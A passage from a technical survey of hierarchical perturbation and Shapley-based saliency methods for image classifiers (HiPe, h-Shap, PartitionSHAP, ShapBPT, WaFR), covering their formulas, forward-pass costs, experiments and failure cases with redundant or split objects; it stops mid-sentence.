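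Cooper and colleagues also checked that HiPe's maps depend on the output being explained. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and made a map for each of the ten outputs. For a handwritten 0, the map for "0" covered the whole ring, while the map for "9" marked the upper curve and the map for "6" marked the left side. These differences show that HiPe does not merely outline whatever is in the image, a fault other researchers had found in some gradient-based methods.

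They also demonstrated HiPe on a network that outlines immune cells on stained biopsy slides. They chose this task because the cells are small and sparse and the slides are too large for slower black-box methods. The maps are detailed, but the paper gives no score for them.

None of the results on photographs are broken down by object size. Cooper and colleagues connect only the fork picture with size, and they only "suspect" that size explains why RISE and extremal perturbations missed the fork. They could have tested this by running RISE with a finer grid and more masks, or by allowing extremal perturbations a smaller area. If the fork had then appeared, its size would have been a much more convincing explanation.

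## Shapley values computed over nested image regions

Like occlusion, HiPe misses evidence that the rest of the image makes redundant. Shapley values can detect it, because they measure how much a region adds to the score in every combination of the other regions. Computing them for an image normally takes far too many forward passes, but h-Shap, PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT reduce the number by working through nested regions.

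### The Shapley value and its cost

Divide an image into $n$ regions and call the full set $N$. For any subset $S$ of these regions, let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the regions in $S$ are visible and the baseline fills the rest. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the rise in score when region $i$ is added to the regions already visible. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$ when all the regions appear in random order. The values of all the regions add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the baseline.

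The formula needs the score of every subset of the $n$ regions, which takes $2^n$ forward passes. Four regions take 16 passes, but the 49 cells of a seven-by-seven grid would take about 560 trillion. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) point out in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* that treating each pixel as a region would take tens of trillions of years for a 10-by-10-pixel image, at one nanosecond per pass. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, but it needs a fixed set of regions.

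### Four quadrants by hand

In a hypothetical example, a photograph has four quadrants, and the model outputs 1 if any visible quadrant contains a dog and 0 otherwise.

If the only dog is in the top-left quadrant, revealing that quadrant raises the score from 0 to 1 whatever else is visible. Its Shapley value is 1, and the other three quadrants get 0.

Now add a second dog in the top-right quadrant. Revealing the top-left quadrant raises the score only if the top-right one is still hidden.

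| Quadrants already visible | Weight | Rise in score from the top-left quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 1/12 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 1/12 | 1 |
| Both bottom quadrants | 1/12 | 1 |
| Top right, with or without others (four subsets) | 1/2 in total | 0 |

The top-left and top-right quadrants therefore each have a value of 1/4 + 3/12 = 1/2. Occlusion would give both dogs a score drop of zero, because when either quadrant alone is hidden, the other dog is enough for the full score.

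If $k$ of the four quadrants contain dogs, each of those $k$ quadrants gets a Shapley value of $1/k$. A quadrant with a dog never scores below 1/4, so in this model it is easy to distinguish from an empty one.

### h-Shap

Teneggi and colleagues repeat this four-quadrant calculation at smaller and smaller scales. Their method, h-Shap (Hierarchical Shap), searches a quadtree:

1. Split the image into four quadrants, run the model on all 16 combinations and calculate the four Shapley values.
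2. Discard every quadrant whose value doesn't exceed a threshold.
3. Split each remaining quadrant in the same way, keeping everything outside it hidden.
4. Stop when the regions reach a smallest size that the user has chosen.
5. Give every pixel in the surviving regions the same positive score and all other pixels zero.

h-Shap hides pixels by replacing them with a baseline, the average of the training images. When it splits a square, it hides everything outside that square, so a dog elsewhere in the photograph can't make a dog inside the square redundant.

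The threshold can be a fixed number, such as zero, or a percentile of all the values at the same depth. A percentile removes weak, noisy values, but it can also remove real targets. Suppose the search has reached four squares. Three of them each have dogs in two quadrants, with a value of 1/2 per quadrant, and the fourth has dogs in all four, with a value of 1/4 per quadrant. The 70th percentile of these 16 values is 1/2, so h-Shap would discard the square with the most dogs.

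The last step also discards the sizes of the Shapley values, so an h-Shap map shows which regions passed the threshold but doesn't rank them.

### What h-Shap guarantees

The guarantees depend on an assumption from multiple-instance learning, in which an image is positive if at least one part of it is. For example, a blood smear counts as infected if it contains at least one infected cell. Teneggi and colleagues assume that each pixel is either important or not, and that the model outputs 1 if at least one important pixel is visible and 0 otherwise.

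If this holds and h-Shap searches down to single pixels with a threshold of zero, its map equals the exact Shapley values. With $K$ important pixels, each gets $1/K$. If the search stops at regions of $a$ pixels, the cosine similarity between the map and the exact values is at least $1/\sqrt{a}$. For regions of 4 by 4 pixels, this minimum is only 0.25, but it is reached only when every marked region contains just one important pixel.

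The number of forward passes is at most $16k\log_4 n$ for an image of $n$ pixels with $k$ relevant regions of the smallest size. For a square image and a smallest region of side $w$, this becomes

$$16\,k\,\log_2\frac{L}{w}.$$

One relevant region 16 pixels wide takes at most 144 passes in an image 8,192 pixels wide, and doubling the image side adds 16.

The bound is far too high for large targets because neighbouring regions share most of their search. For a 128-pixel target in the centre of a 256-pixel image, with a smallest region of 8 pixels, the bound is 20,480 passes, but h-Shap splits only 89 squares, which takes 1,424 passes. HiPe took a similar number, 1,508, for a target of that size under the additive model.

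The assumption becomes less realistic as the regions shrink, since no classifier can recognise a dog from one pixel. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Teneggi and colleagues show maps of one malaria-infected cell made with minimum region sizes of 80, 20 and 5 pixels. The map breaks down at 5 pixels because the classifier can't recognise such a small piece of the cell.

They suggest trying successively smaller regions and stopping before the map fails, which needs no extra passes. That should work when all the targets are about the same size, but one minimum region size may not suit both a fork and a fridge. Regions small enough to outline the fork may show too little of the fridge, which would then vanish from the map despite passing every coarser test. An implementation could avoid this by keeping a square on the map if none of its quadrants passes alone.

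### Tests of h-Shap

Teneggi and colleagues chose three tasks in which the presence of one object determines the label. They explained only positive images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

| Object | Image size in pixels | Classifier accuracy | Images explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cross among other shapes | 100 × 120 | over 99% | 300 with one cross, 300 with six |
| A malaria parasite at one stage of its growth | 1,200 × 1,600 | over 99% | 112 |
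| A green traffic light | 960 × 1,280 | about 95% | 300 |

They compared the maps with the known positions of the objects using the F1 score, which is high only if a map marks most of the object and little else. In all three tasks, h-Shap scored higher than the other Shapley-based methods, including PartitionSHAP, and was 10 to 100 times faster. Grad-CAM was faster still but less accurate. The other methods did worse with one cross than with six, while h-Shap did equally well with both. The workshop version reports the same advantage with slightly less accurate classifiers for malaria (94%) and traffic lights (93%).

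The F1 scores probably exaggerate the difference between the methods. Teneggi and colleagues counted a pixel as marked if its score exceeded 0.000001, so a map with high scores on the traffic light and scores barely above that threshold elsewhere counts as marking most of the image. h-Shap avoids this penalty because it sets every discarded region to exactly zero. The tasks also suit h-Shap's assumption. The crosses were all 10 pixels wide, so that task doesn't test whether h-Shap can find targets of different sizes.

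### Owen values and PartitionSHAP

Owen values reduce the number of combinations by grouping the regions in advance. When calculating a region's value, the method shows or hides the other members of its group individually, but shows or hides each of the other groups as a whole.

PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP software library of Shapley-based methods, applies this idea at every level of a binary tree. For images, the usual tree halves the picture along its longer side, then halves each half, and so on down to pixels. Two rounds of halving give the same four quadrants as one split in h-Shap. A contributor on GitHub argues that this version should be called the Winter value, because Owen values have only one level of groups.

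Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the rule as a short recursion. Let $T$ be a region with halves $T_1$ and $T_2$, and let $Q$ be the area outside $T$ that is already visible. The credit of a pixel $i$ in $T_1$ is

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2, T_1).$$

PartitionSHAP evaluates each half twice, once with the other half hidden and once with it visible, and averages the results. When it doesn't split a region any further, it divides the region's credit equally among its pixels.

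The credit a region gets can depend on how the tree divides the image. Suppose that two dogs are in the two left quadrants and a third is in the top-right quadrant. The ordinary Shapley formula gives each of these quadrants 1/3. But if the tree first splits the image into left and right halves, each half gets 1/2, so the two left quadrants get 1/4 each and the top-right quadrant gets 1/2. For additive models, the choice of tree doesn't affect the credit, because Owen values always equal Shapley values.

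The credits add up to the total change in score for any tree. A user can therefore make two comparisons that HiPe's scores don't allow. Adding up the pixel credits within the fork and within the fridge shows how their total contributions compare, and comparing single pixels shows where the evidence is densest.

### How far a limited budget reaches

Each level of cuts doubles both the number of regions and the number of contexts (combinations of hidden and visible surroundings) in which PartitionSHAP has to test each region. A full tree with $d$ levels therefore takes about $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 4^d$ passes. Four levels produce 16 regions and take 170 passes plus two to start. Reaching every pixel of a $256 \times 256$ image takes 16 levels and about 2.9 billion passes.

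PartitionSHAP therefore limits the number of passes, by default to 500 in an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*. The program keeps a queue of regions, each in a particular context. At each step, it multiplies each region's change in score by the weight of its context, splits the region with the largest result, and uses two passes to evaluate the halves. When it reaches the limit, it spreads each unsplit region's credit over that region's pixels. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* documentation, this is reasonable for images, where it makes sense to credit a continuous area.

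This search skips empty regions but not repeated contexts. Suppose that the score depends only on whether a 16-pixel target is visible, and that the target exactly fills one region of the tree. After one cut, the half that contains the target changes the score in two contexts. After two cuts, the quarter that contains it does so in four, and so on. All the contexts at a level have equal weight, so the program opens all of them before it goes deeper. Isolating the target takes

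$$2\left(\frac{L}{w}\right)^2$$

passes, about twice as many as occlusion with separate windows of the same size.

| Image side $L$ | h-Shap | PartitionSHAP | PartitionSHAP, one context | Occlusion, 16-pixel windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 512 | 18 | 257 |
| 1,024 | 96 | 8,192 | 26 | 4,097 |
| 8,192 | 144 | 524,288 | 38 | 262,145 |

With its default budget of 500 passes, PartitionSHAP can narrow the target down to about 14 by 14 pixels in a 224-pixel image, but only to about 512 by 512 pixels when $L = 8{,}192$. At this budget, its regions grow with the image, as they do in some other methods.

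Danese and colleagues say that the computation PartitionSHAP needs grows with $k \log L$, where $k$ is the number of relevant nodes per level. This estimate seems too low for the default setting, because $k$ doubles at every level if it counts each context separately.

The fourth column of the table uses a SHAP option that tests each region in only one context, with everything else either always hidden or always visible. This option needs very few passes. However, if the surroundings are always visible, the search can't separate two interchangeable dogs in different halves of the image, because hiding either half alone doesn't change the score. The search finds both dogs when the surroundings are always hidden, but it then misses a target that the tree has cut in two if the model needs the whole target. The default setting can handle both cases because it tests each region in both contexts.

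### ShapBPT

ShapBPT uses the same recursion as PartitionSHAP but builds a different tree. Because every extra cut takes so much computation, Rashid and colleagues want the tree to separate objects from their surroundings in as few cuts as possible.

They build the tree from the bottom up, starting with single pixels. At each step, they merge the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

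$$\text{colour range}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

where all three quantities describe the merged region and the first term adds up the squared ranges of the colour channels. The process continues until one region covers the whole image. The result is a binary partition tree, which engineers originally developed to represent images at several scales.

In a photograph of a plain black fork on a plain white table, merging two black pixels or two white pixels gives a colour range of zero, so these merges happen first. The last merge joins the fork to the table, so the first cut of a search from the top separates the fork exactly. This takes four passes in total, whatever the size of the fork or the photograph.

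Real scenes need more cuts. For example, a faint lesion may merge with healthy tissue early in the tree's construction, so that the tree separates the two only near the level of single pixels. Ordinary superpixels would never separate them. ShapBPT could, but it may run out of passes before it reaches that level.

Rashid and colleagues removed parts of the merging rule in a small test on 100 photographs with 100 passes each. They measured the highest overlap (IoU) between the map and the annotated object across all cut-offs. The overlap fell by 24% without the colour term and by 4% without the perimeter term.

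The ShapBPT paper isn't clear about the order in which the method splits regions. The main text describes choosing the region with the most credit, as PartitionSHAP roughly does, but the pseudo-code in the appendix orders regions only by the weight of their context. If the program followed the pseudo-code, it would split every region at one level before going to the next, and 500 passes wouldn't complete even five levels.

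### Tests of ShapBPT

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with PartitionSHAP's ordinary rectangular tree at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 passes. They also tested LIME and, where the model allowed it, methods that use gradients or activations. The seven experiments covered three ImageNet classifiers, an object detector, a face-attribute network, a defect detector and an artificial linear model. Most experiments used 270 to 620 images.

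ShapBPT did best overall on Deletion, Insertion and overlap with the annotated object, and 100 passes were enough for it to do better than most of the other methods. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, though, the rectangular tree scored slightly better on Insertion, and Grad-CAM overlapped with the objects about as well as ShapBPT.

ShapBPT's regions follow visible outlines, so its maps tend to fill whole objects. This raises their overlap scores even if the classifier relies only on part of the object, such as a dog's face.

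The experiment with the linear model avoids this problem. The model's score was the visible fraction of the annotated object, so every pixel of the object mattered equally. Because the model is additive, both trees would produce the same map with unlimited passes, and any difference between their maps comes from how quickly each tree isolates the object. On 574 images, ShapBPT scored better at every budget, and the rectangular tree needed a much larger budget to match it. This is good evidence that following image edges reduces the number of passes needed, at least for objects with visible outlines.

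In a user study, 20 graduate students ranked four maps for each of four photographs by how helpful they were for understanding the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangular tree in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangular tree was statistically significant, but its leads over Grad-CAM ($p = 0.079$) and LIME ($p = 0.092$) were not significant at the 5% level. The students liked the clear, sharp outlines, but such outlines don't show that a map is faithful to the model.

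Rashid and colleagues left h-Shap out of their experiments because it handles only models with a yes-or-no output, so the results don't show whether h-Shap or their own method finds small targets better. They think h-Shap would also benefit from their tree. They also considered building a tree from Segment Anything's outlines, but those overlap and don't form a nested hierarchy.

### The smallest region, and objects that the tree cuts

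In h-Shap, the user sets the smallest region. Image size hardly restricts this choice, since each doubling adds only one level to the hierarchy, but the region must show enough of the target for the model to recognise it. PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT can test smaller pieces because they also test them with the surroundings visible, but their evaluation budget limits how small the pieces can be. The smallest region PartitionSHAP can reach within that budget grows with the image, while in ShapBPT it depends mainly on how clearly the target stands out from its surroundings.

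The methods also differ when a cut goes through an object. Suppose a dog is in the exact centre of the image, so that each quadrant contains a quarter of it, and the model detects the dog only when all of it is visible. Each quadrant completes the dog only if it is added last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. With a threshold of zero, h-Shap keeps all four quadrants and then examines each one alone. No quadrant contains the whole dog, so every value at the next level is zero and the map is blank.

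Teneggi and colleagues call it a minor limitation that objects can be split between quadrants, and suggest averaging the maps from several shifted versions of the grid. Shifting should help when the object fits inside a square, but it can't once the squares are smaller than the part the model needs, because every position of the grid then cuts through that part.

PartitionSHAP can find all four quarters of the dog, because one of its contexts for each quadrant leaves the other three visible. But if the budget runs out early, it spreads each quarter's credit over a rectangle that may be mostly background. ShapBPT tests the same kinds of context and is less likely to cut through an object with a clear outline. Its regions, like superpixels, may still split an object with a strong pattern.

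## Quadtree search combined with wavelet regression

HiPe leaves coarse scores on the areas it stops examining, and h-Shap sets discarded areas to zero, so neither method ranks these areas in detail. Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), which Danese and colleagues designed for very large images, also searches from large squares to small ones. It then uses random masks and a regression to rank the areas that the search left unresolved.

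### The algorithm

If an image is larger than the model's usual input, which is 224 pixels wide for many classifiers, WaFR works like this:

1. Run the model on the untouched image. Then hide each square of a 4 × 4 grid in turn and record the score drops.
2. Find the largest drop, ignoring signs. Split every square whose own drop, also ignoring its sign, is more than a quarter of the largest.
3. Hide each of the new squares in turn and repeat step 2, comparing only squares of this size.
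4. Stop when the squares are 8 pixels wide or slightly smaller.
5. Hide random combinations of patches from a 16 × 16 grid, using 127 masks, and fit a regression that estimates how much each patch contributes.
6. Rank the small squares from the search first and everything else by the regression.

WaFR ignores signs because a region that lowers the score is also relevant to the output. HiPe would treat such a region as empty. WaFR also compares drops at only one depth, whereas HiPe keeps adding to the same map, which slows its search.

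WaFR's threshold is a quarter of the largest drop, so the square with the largest drop passes unless that drop is zero. The search therefore continues to the smallest squares unless every drop is zero or WaFR runs out of forward passes. Like HiPe, it may follow small, meaningless fluctuations if the image contains no clear evidence.

When Danese and colleagues lowered the threshold from a quarter to a tenth, the average number of passes on artificial scenes 2,048 pixels wide rose from 220 to 278, and Deletion did not improve. Refining to 4 pixels instead of 8 raised EPG by about 0.05 but took about 25% more passes.

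### Counting the forward passes

The search starts with one pass for the untouched image and 16 for the first squares. Each split then creates four new squares, which take one pass each. If WaFR splits $n_\ell$ squares at depth $\ell$, and never more than $k$ at any depth, the search takes

$$N = 1 + 16 + 4\sum_{\ell=0}^{D-1} n_\ell \;\le\; 17 + 4kD$$

passes, where $D$ is the number of levels of splitting. The first squares are $L/4$ pixels wide and each level halves them, so reaching 8 pixels takes

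$$D = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{L}{4 \times 8} \right\rceil$$

levels.

At $L = 8{,}192$, the first squares are 2,048 pixels wide, and halving them eight times reduces them to 8 pixels. If WaFR splits only one square at each level, the search takes $17 + 4 \times 1 \times 8 = 49$ passes. The random masks bring the total to 176. One artificial scene of this size took 176 passes and 5.2 seconds.

The next table gives the maximum total for other cases, including the 127 masks.

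| Image side $L$ | Levels $D$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 156 | 192 | 336 |
| 1,024 | 5 | 164 | 224 | 464 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 176 | 272 | 656 |

Doubling the image's side length adds one level and at most $4k$ passes. On the artificial scenes, which contain one checkerboard each, Danese and colleagues measured an average increase of 4.7 passes per doubling, so the search usually split little more than one square per level.

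The search differs slightly on whole pathology slides. Its smallest square is a 224-pixel tile, it splits only squares whose removal lowers the score, and it takes one more pass to test the completely hidden slide. The median total on these slides was coincidentally also 176.

### Evidence that is spread out

The bound is useful only if $k$ stays small, and $k$ grows when the evidence covers many squares. In the additive model, for example, a 128-pixel target in the centre of a 256-pixel image exactly fills the four central squares of the first grid. Every part of the target causes the same drop, so WaFR splits 4 squares, then 16, then 64. These 84 splits bring the total to 353 search passes, compared with 1,508 passes for HiPe. The bound is 785 passes because it assumes 64 splits at every level.

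Several separate targets have a similar effect. When Danese and colleagues increased the number of targets from 1 to 16, using an additive stand-in for the classifier, the average total rose from 178 to 585 passes at $L = 1{,}024$ and from 201 to 772 at $L = 8{,}192$. WaFR found at least 95% of the targets. In real tissue, even a single lesion can cover many small squares. On pathology images 8,192 pixels wide, the average number of splits per level rose from 3.3 at the coarsest level to 27.4 at the finest.

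WaFR stops searching after 1,921 passes, which leaves room for the 127 masks within a limit of 2,048. If it has too few passes left to split every square that qualifies, it splits those with the largest drops.

A target 1,024 pixels wide in an 8,192-pixel image would reach this limit if all parts of the target were equally important. If the target lines up with the grid, WaFR can divide all of it into 1,024 squares, each 32 pixels wide, but it can split only 134 of them again. The choice of which squares to split would be arbitrary because their drops are all equal. Danese and colleagues ran 1,007 searches on industrial photographs and pathology images, and none reached the limit, although one took 1,857 passes.

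### Haar wavelets and the coarse baseline

Haar wavelets describe a set of values by its overall average and a series of differences, from coarse to fine. For example, the values 9, 7, 3 and 1 have an average of 5. The first pair averages 8 and the second 2, so each pair's average is 3 away from the overall average. Within each pair, each value is 1 away from the pair's average. The numbers 5, 3, 1 and 1 therefore contain all the information in the original four values. The value 9 is $5 + 3 + 1$, and 7 is $5 + 3 - 1$.

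For an image, the same procedure compares the four quarters of a square and records three differences: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal pair against the other. Leaving out the finest differences produces a blocky version of the image, in which each block has the average colour of the pixels it covers.

WaFR uses such a version, with a 16 × 16 grid of blocks, as its baseline. It hides squares of the image and fills them from the blocky version, whereas the WCAM method of Kasmi and colleagues masks the wavelet coefficients themselves. At $L = 8{,}192$, each block is 512 pixels wide, so an 8-pixel square takes the average colour of the 512-pixel block around it. This can hide a small plain object, which HiPe's baseline cannot, but an object that fills whole blocks with one colour stays visible.

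The coarse baseline reduces the number of passes the search needs. For example, hiding the square with a defect might lower the score by 4.0, but a large plain grey square might shift it by 1.2 even where there is no defect. All 16 squares would then exceed the threshold of 1.0, so WaFR would split them all and need 64 passes at the next level. If the coarse average keeps the background shifts down to 0.3, WaFR splits only the square with the defect and needs 4 passes.

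Danese and colleagues measured this reduction on 100 photographs from VisA, a dataset of industrial products with annotated defects. The search took an average of 142.7 passes with plain grey and 97.7 with the coarse baseline, which avoided about 11 unnecessary splits per photograph. On Real-IAD, another industrial dataset, the average fell from 121.5 to 100.8 passes.

The maps also had more of their positive score on the defects, with EPG on VisA rising from 0.575 to 0.668. Plain grey did better on Deletion by 0.042, but that test also replaced removed pixels with grey, so it may favour maps made with grey. When Danese and colleagues used a blurred image in the Deletion test instead, the coarse baseline did better by 0.024.

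### The regression

For the regression, WaFR divides the image into 16 × 16 patches, whatever its size. It draws the masks much as RISE does, but shows or hides each patch as a whole. It then fits an additive model to the scores $y_i$:

$$y_i \approx s_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{256} m_{ij}\, s_j,$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps patch $j$ and 0 if it hides it, and $s_j$ is the patch's effect on the score.

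There are 256 unknown effects and only 127 scores, so many different sets of effects would fit perfectly. WaFR chooses between them by preferring a simple description. It writes the effects as a combination of single patches and Haar wavelets,

$$s = 2\gamma + \Psi^{\top}\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ holds one coefficient for each patch, $\beta$ holds the wavelet coefficients and the matrix $\Psi$ contains the wavelet patterns. The regression minimises

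$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i - s_0 - \sum_j m_{ij}s_j\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\Bigl(\sum_j|\gamma_j| + \sum_j|\beta_j|\Bigr),$$

with $n = 127$. The penalty on absolute values sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which is why this is called a sparse regression. WaFR chooses $\lambda$ for each image by checking how well the fitted model predicts scores it hasn't seen.

A few coefficients can now describe evidence of very different sizes. The next table gives the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, for blocks that line up with the wavelet grid and whose patches each have an effect of 1.

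| Block of patches | Single-patch coefficients only | Wavelet coefficients only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 × 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 16 × 16 | 128 | 16 |

Single patches describe small areas more efficiently, while wavelets are more efficient for large ones. The factor of 2 in the formula for $s$ determines the size at which wavelets become more efficient. Without it, they would already be more efficient for the 4 × 4 block.

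A sparse regression gives many patches the same effect, often zero, so it can't rank them all. WaFR breaks these ties with a second estimate $d$, the average score over the masks that keep a patch minus the average over those that hide it. This is close to what RISE measures, but with the background level removed. WaFR rescales both estimates to a maximum magnitude of 1, then adds them, giving $d$ a weight of 0.15.

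### Joining the two maps

The search has its own map, which combines the drops from squares of different sizes. For a pixel $u$, let $\ell(u)$ be the depth of the smallest tested square that contains it. Its score is

$$a_{\text{tree}}(u) = \sum_{Q \ni u} 2^{-(\ell(u) - \ell(Q))}\, \frac{\max(\Delta(Q), 0)}{|Q|^2}.$$

The sum covers every tested square $Q$ that contains the pixel, where $\ell(Q)$ is the square's depth and $|Q|$ is its area. Negative drops guide the search but don't count towards this score.

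A square one level higher has four times the area, so dividing by the squared area reduces its contribution by a factor of 16, and the power of 2 halves what remains. If a square and the larger one around it cause the same drop, the larger one therefore contributes only 1/32 as much. This prevents coarse squares from spreading a small target's score over its surroundings.

It also strongly favours small targets. Suppose that in a photograph 256 pixels wide, a fridge exactly fills a 64-pixel square and adds 4.0 to the score, while a fork exactly fills an 8-pixel square elsewhere and adds 1.2. (The fork's earlier value of 1.0 would only equal the first threshold, so WaFR wouldn't split its square.) The search splits both objects down to 16-pixel squares. Each square of the fridge then causes a drop of 0.25, less than a quarter of the fork's 1.2, so WaFR continues only with the fork.

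The formula gives a pixel on the fork about 70 times the score of a pixel on the fridge, although the fork has only 19 times as much evidence per pixel and the fridge contributes over three times as much in total. WaFR's scores are therefore no better than HiPe's for comparing the importance of objects of different sizes.

To join the maps, WaFR keeps the search's positive scores only for squares smaller than a regression patch. It gives all other pixels negative scores, in the order set by the regression. In the 256-pixel photograph, the patches are 16 pixels wide, so the fork's 8-pixel square keeps its positive score but the fridge's 16-pixel squares don't. If the same objects appeared in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, the patches would be 64 pixels wide and the fridge would keep its positive score too.

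Making the other scores negative doesn't change the order of the pixels, so it has no effect on the Pointing Game, Deletion or Insertion. But it raises EPG, which counts only positive scores. When Danese and colleagues kept the regression's own signs instead, EPG fell from 0.648 to 0.620 on VisA and from 0.895 to 0.865 on Real-IAD. These drops are small, so WaFR's high EPG scores don't depend much on this choice.

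### When WaFR skips the search

If the image is no larger than the model's usual input, WaFR uses only the regression, which requires 1,023 masks and one pass for the untouched image. In a 224-pixel photograph, each patch is 14 pixels wide, which is already fairly fine.

Danese and colleagues tested this rule by running each version where WaFR wouldn't normally use it. On 100 photographs 224 pixels wide, the search did worse than the regression alone on Deletion, Insertion and µ-Fidelity, but it used 306 passes on average to the regression's 1,024, which may explain some of the difference. On VisA photographs 512 pixels wide, the search reached an EPG of 0.664 with 198 passes, while the regression reached 0.408 with 1,024.

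Because of the switch, a larger image can take fewer passes. A photograph 224 pixels wide takes 1,024, but the artificial scenes 256 pixels wide took an average of only 168. WaFR also isn't equivariant under resizing, since enlarging a photograph from 224 to 256 pixels changes which algorithm it uses.

### Removing one part at a time

Danese and colleagues removed parts of WaFR to see what each contributes. Their results include AUROC, the probability that a random pixel on the target ranks above a random pixel in the surrounding area. A random map scores 0.5. On the pathology slides, they compared whole tiles instead of pixels.

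| Version | Artificial scenes, Pointing Game | VisA, EPG | VisA, AUROC | Slides, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.997 | 0.668 | 0.916 | 0.947 |
| No search | 0.665 | 0.246 | 0.901 | 0.938 |
| No random masks or regression | 0.997 | 0.664 | 0.796 | 0.906 |
| No wavelets in the regression | 0.997 | 0.668 | 0.915 | 0.946 |

Without the search, WaFR hit the target in only two-thirds of the artificial scenes. This average probably understates how much the search helps on the largest images, because most scenes were at most 1,024 pixels wide. A regression patch is 64 pixels wide at that size and 512 pixels wide at $L = 8{,}192$. AUROC fell only slightly, so the regression alone can still find the right area, even if it doesn't locate the target precisely.

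Removing the regression left the Pointing Game score unchanged. The joining rule almost guarantees this, because the highest-ranked pixel comes from the search whenever the search finds a small square with a positive score. But AUROC fell by 0.120 on VisA and 0.041 on the slides, which suggests that the regression ranks the unresolved areas much better than their coarse score drops do.

Someone who only wants to locate a target could therefore skip the regression, which would save 72% of the passes in the 176-pass example. Even for a full ranking, 127 masks may be more than necessary, since the results barely changed with more than 63.

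The wavelets in the regression made almost no difference on large images. They helped more at 224 pixels, where WaFR uses the regression alone. With 127 masks and a ResNet-50, adding them raised Insertion from 0.667 to 0.690. When Danese and colleagues scrambled the positions of the patches within the wavelets, so that each wavelet grouped patches from all over the image, Insertion was still 0.683. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the wavelets matching the layout of the image. For large images, the main benefit of the wavelet approach is the coarse baseline, which only requires averaging the colours in each block.

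## When a coarse region is wrongly discarded

HiPe, h-Shap and WaFR save forward passes by not looking inside large regions that seem unimportant. Teneggi and colleagues start from the observation that if an area of an image is uninformative, its parts must be uninformative too. That is true, but a search can't measure directly whether an area is informative. It measures how the model's output changes, and hiding a region with important contents can leave the output almost unchanged. The search therefore relies on a stronger assumption:

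$$|\Delta(Q)| \text{ is small} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no part of } Q \text{ is worth examining}.$$

Danese and colleagues state this assumption openly and say that it doesn't guarantee that WaFR will find every relevant structure.

Discarding a square because hiding it doesn't lower the score is safest when hiding more of the image never raises the score. Hiding part of the square then can't cause a larger drop than hiding all of it, so smaller windows wouldn't have found anything there either. But occlusion can miss evidence whatever the window size, and the condition fails when the image contains evidence against the class, because hiding that evidence raises the score.

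### Two copies, either of which is enough

Suppose a photograph shows two forks, and the score is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding either fork alone leaves the score at 1. If the forks are in different squares of WaFR's first grid, all 16 drops are zero. If they are in the same square, hiding that square causes a drop of 1, and the search continues until a split separates the forks. After that, every drop is zero, so the search can locate only the last square that contained both forks.

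Exact ties like this are rare in trained networks. Suppose instead that the network gives the two forks local scores of 5.0 and 4.8 and outputs the larger one. Hiding the stronger fork lowers the output by 0.2, while hiding the weaker one doesn't change it. Since 0.2 is the largest drop in the image, WaFR narrows its search to the stronger fork and never examines the weaker one. This probably explains an example from Danese and colleagues in which a model needs only one of several copies of the target. WaFR found one of two copies in one scene and one of four in another.

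Some networks combine local scores more gently, with the log-sum-exp function. For two forks with local scores $a_1$ and $a_2$, the output is

$$f = \ln\left(e^{a_1} + e^{a_2}\right).$$

If the scores are equal, hiding either fork lowers the output by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and WaFR finds both. If the second fork's local score is more than about 1 below the first's, hiding that fork lowers the output by less than a quarter of the largest drop, so WaFR discards it.

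Danese and colleagues placed two or four copies of the target in artificial scenes 2,048 pixels wide and explained networks they had trained to detect it. WaFR, h-Shap, occlusion and RISE each recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies. A method that always found exactly one copy would recover 50% in scenes with two copies and 25% in scenes with four. WaFR had the highest average AUROC (0.974 with two copies and 0.942 with four), perhaps because its regression ranked some missed copies above their surroundings.

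Of the 45 pathology slides that Danese and colleagues used for localisation, 41 had more than one annotated tumour area. The top 5% of tissue patches in WaFR's maps touched 52% of these areas on average, compared with 14% to 39% for the other perturbation-based methods. Some of the missed areas may have been redundant, but others may have been too small or faint to affect the classifier.

A map can correctly omit a redundant copy, such as the weaker fork, if someone wants to know which single change would alter the output. But a pathologist who wants to see all the tissue that the classifier can recognise as tumour needs a map that includes every copy.

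### When large squares help

Searching from coarse to fine can also reduce the problem, because a large square hides neighbouring copies together. Danese and colleagues compared WaFR with an exhaustive test that hid one 224-pixel patch at a time, on ten tumour slides with a second slide classifier. The exhaustive test took a median of 18,299 forward passes and had an AUROC of 0.561, hardly better than a random map. WaFR took 200 passes and had an AUROC of 0.939.

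The exhaustive test's highest-ranked patch was on tumour in every slide, so it found some evidence. It probably failed to rank the rest because hiding one of many similar patches barely changes the output. Hiding a larger square doesn't help when the similar patches are far apart.

### Joint effects

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge a more general version of this problem. HiPe can't capture two separate features whose joint effect is greater than the sum of their individual effects, because it hides only one area at a time. For two regions $A$ and $B$, the difference is

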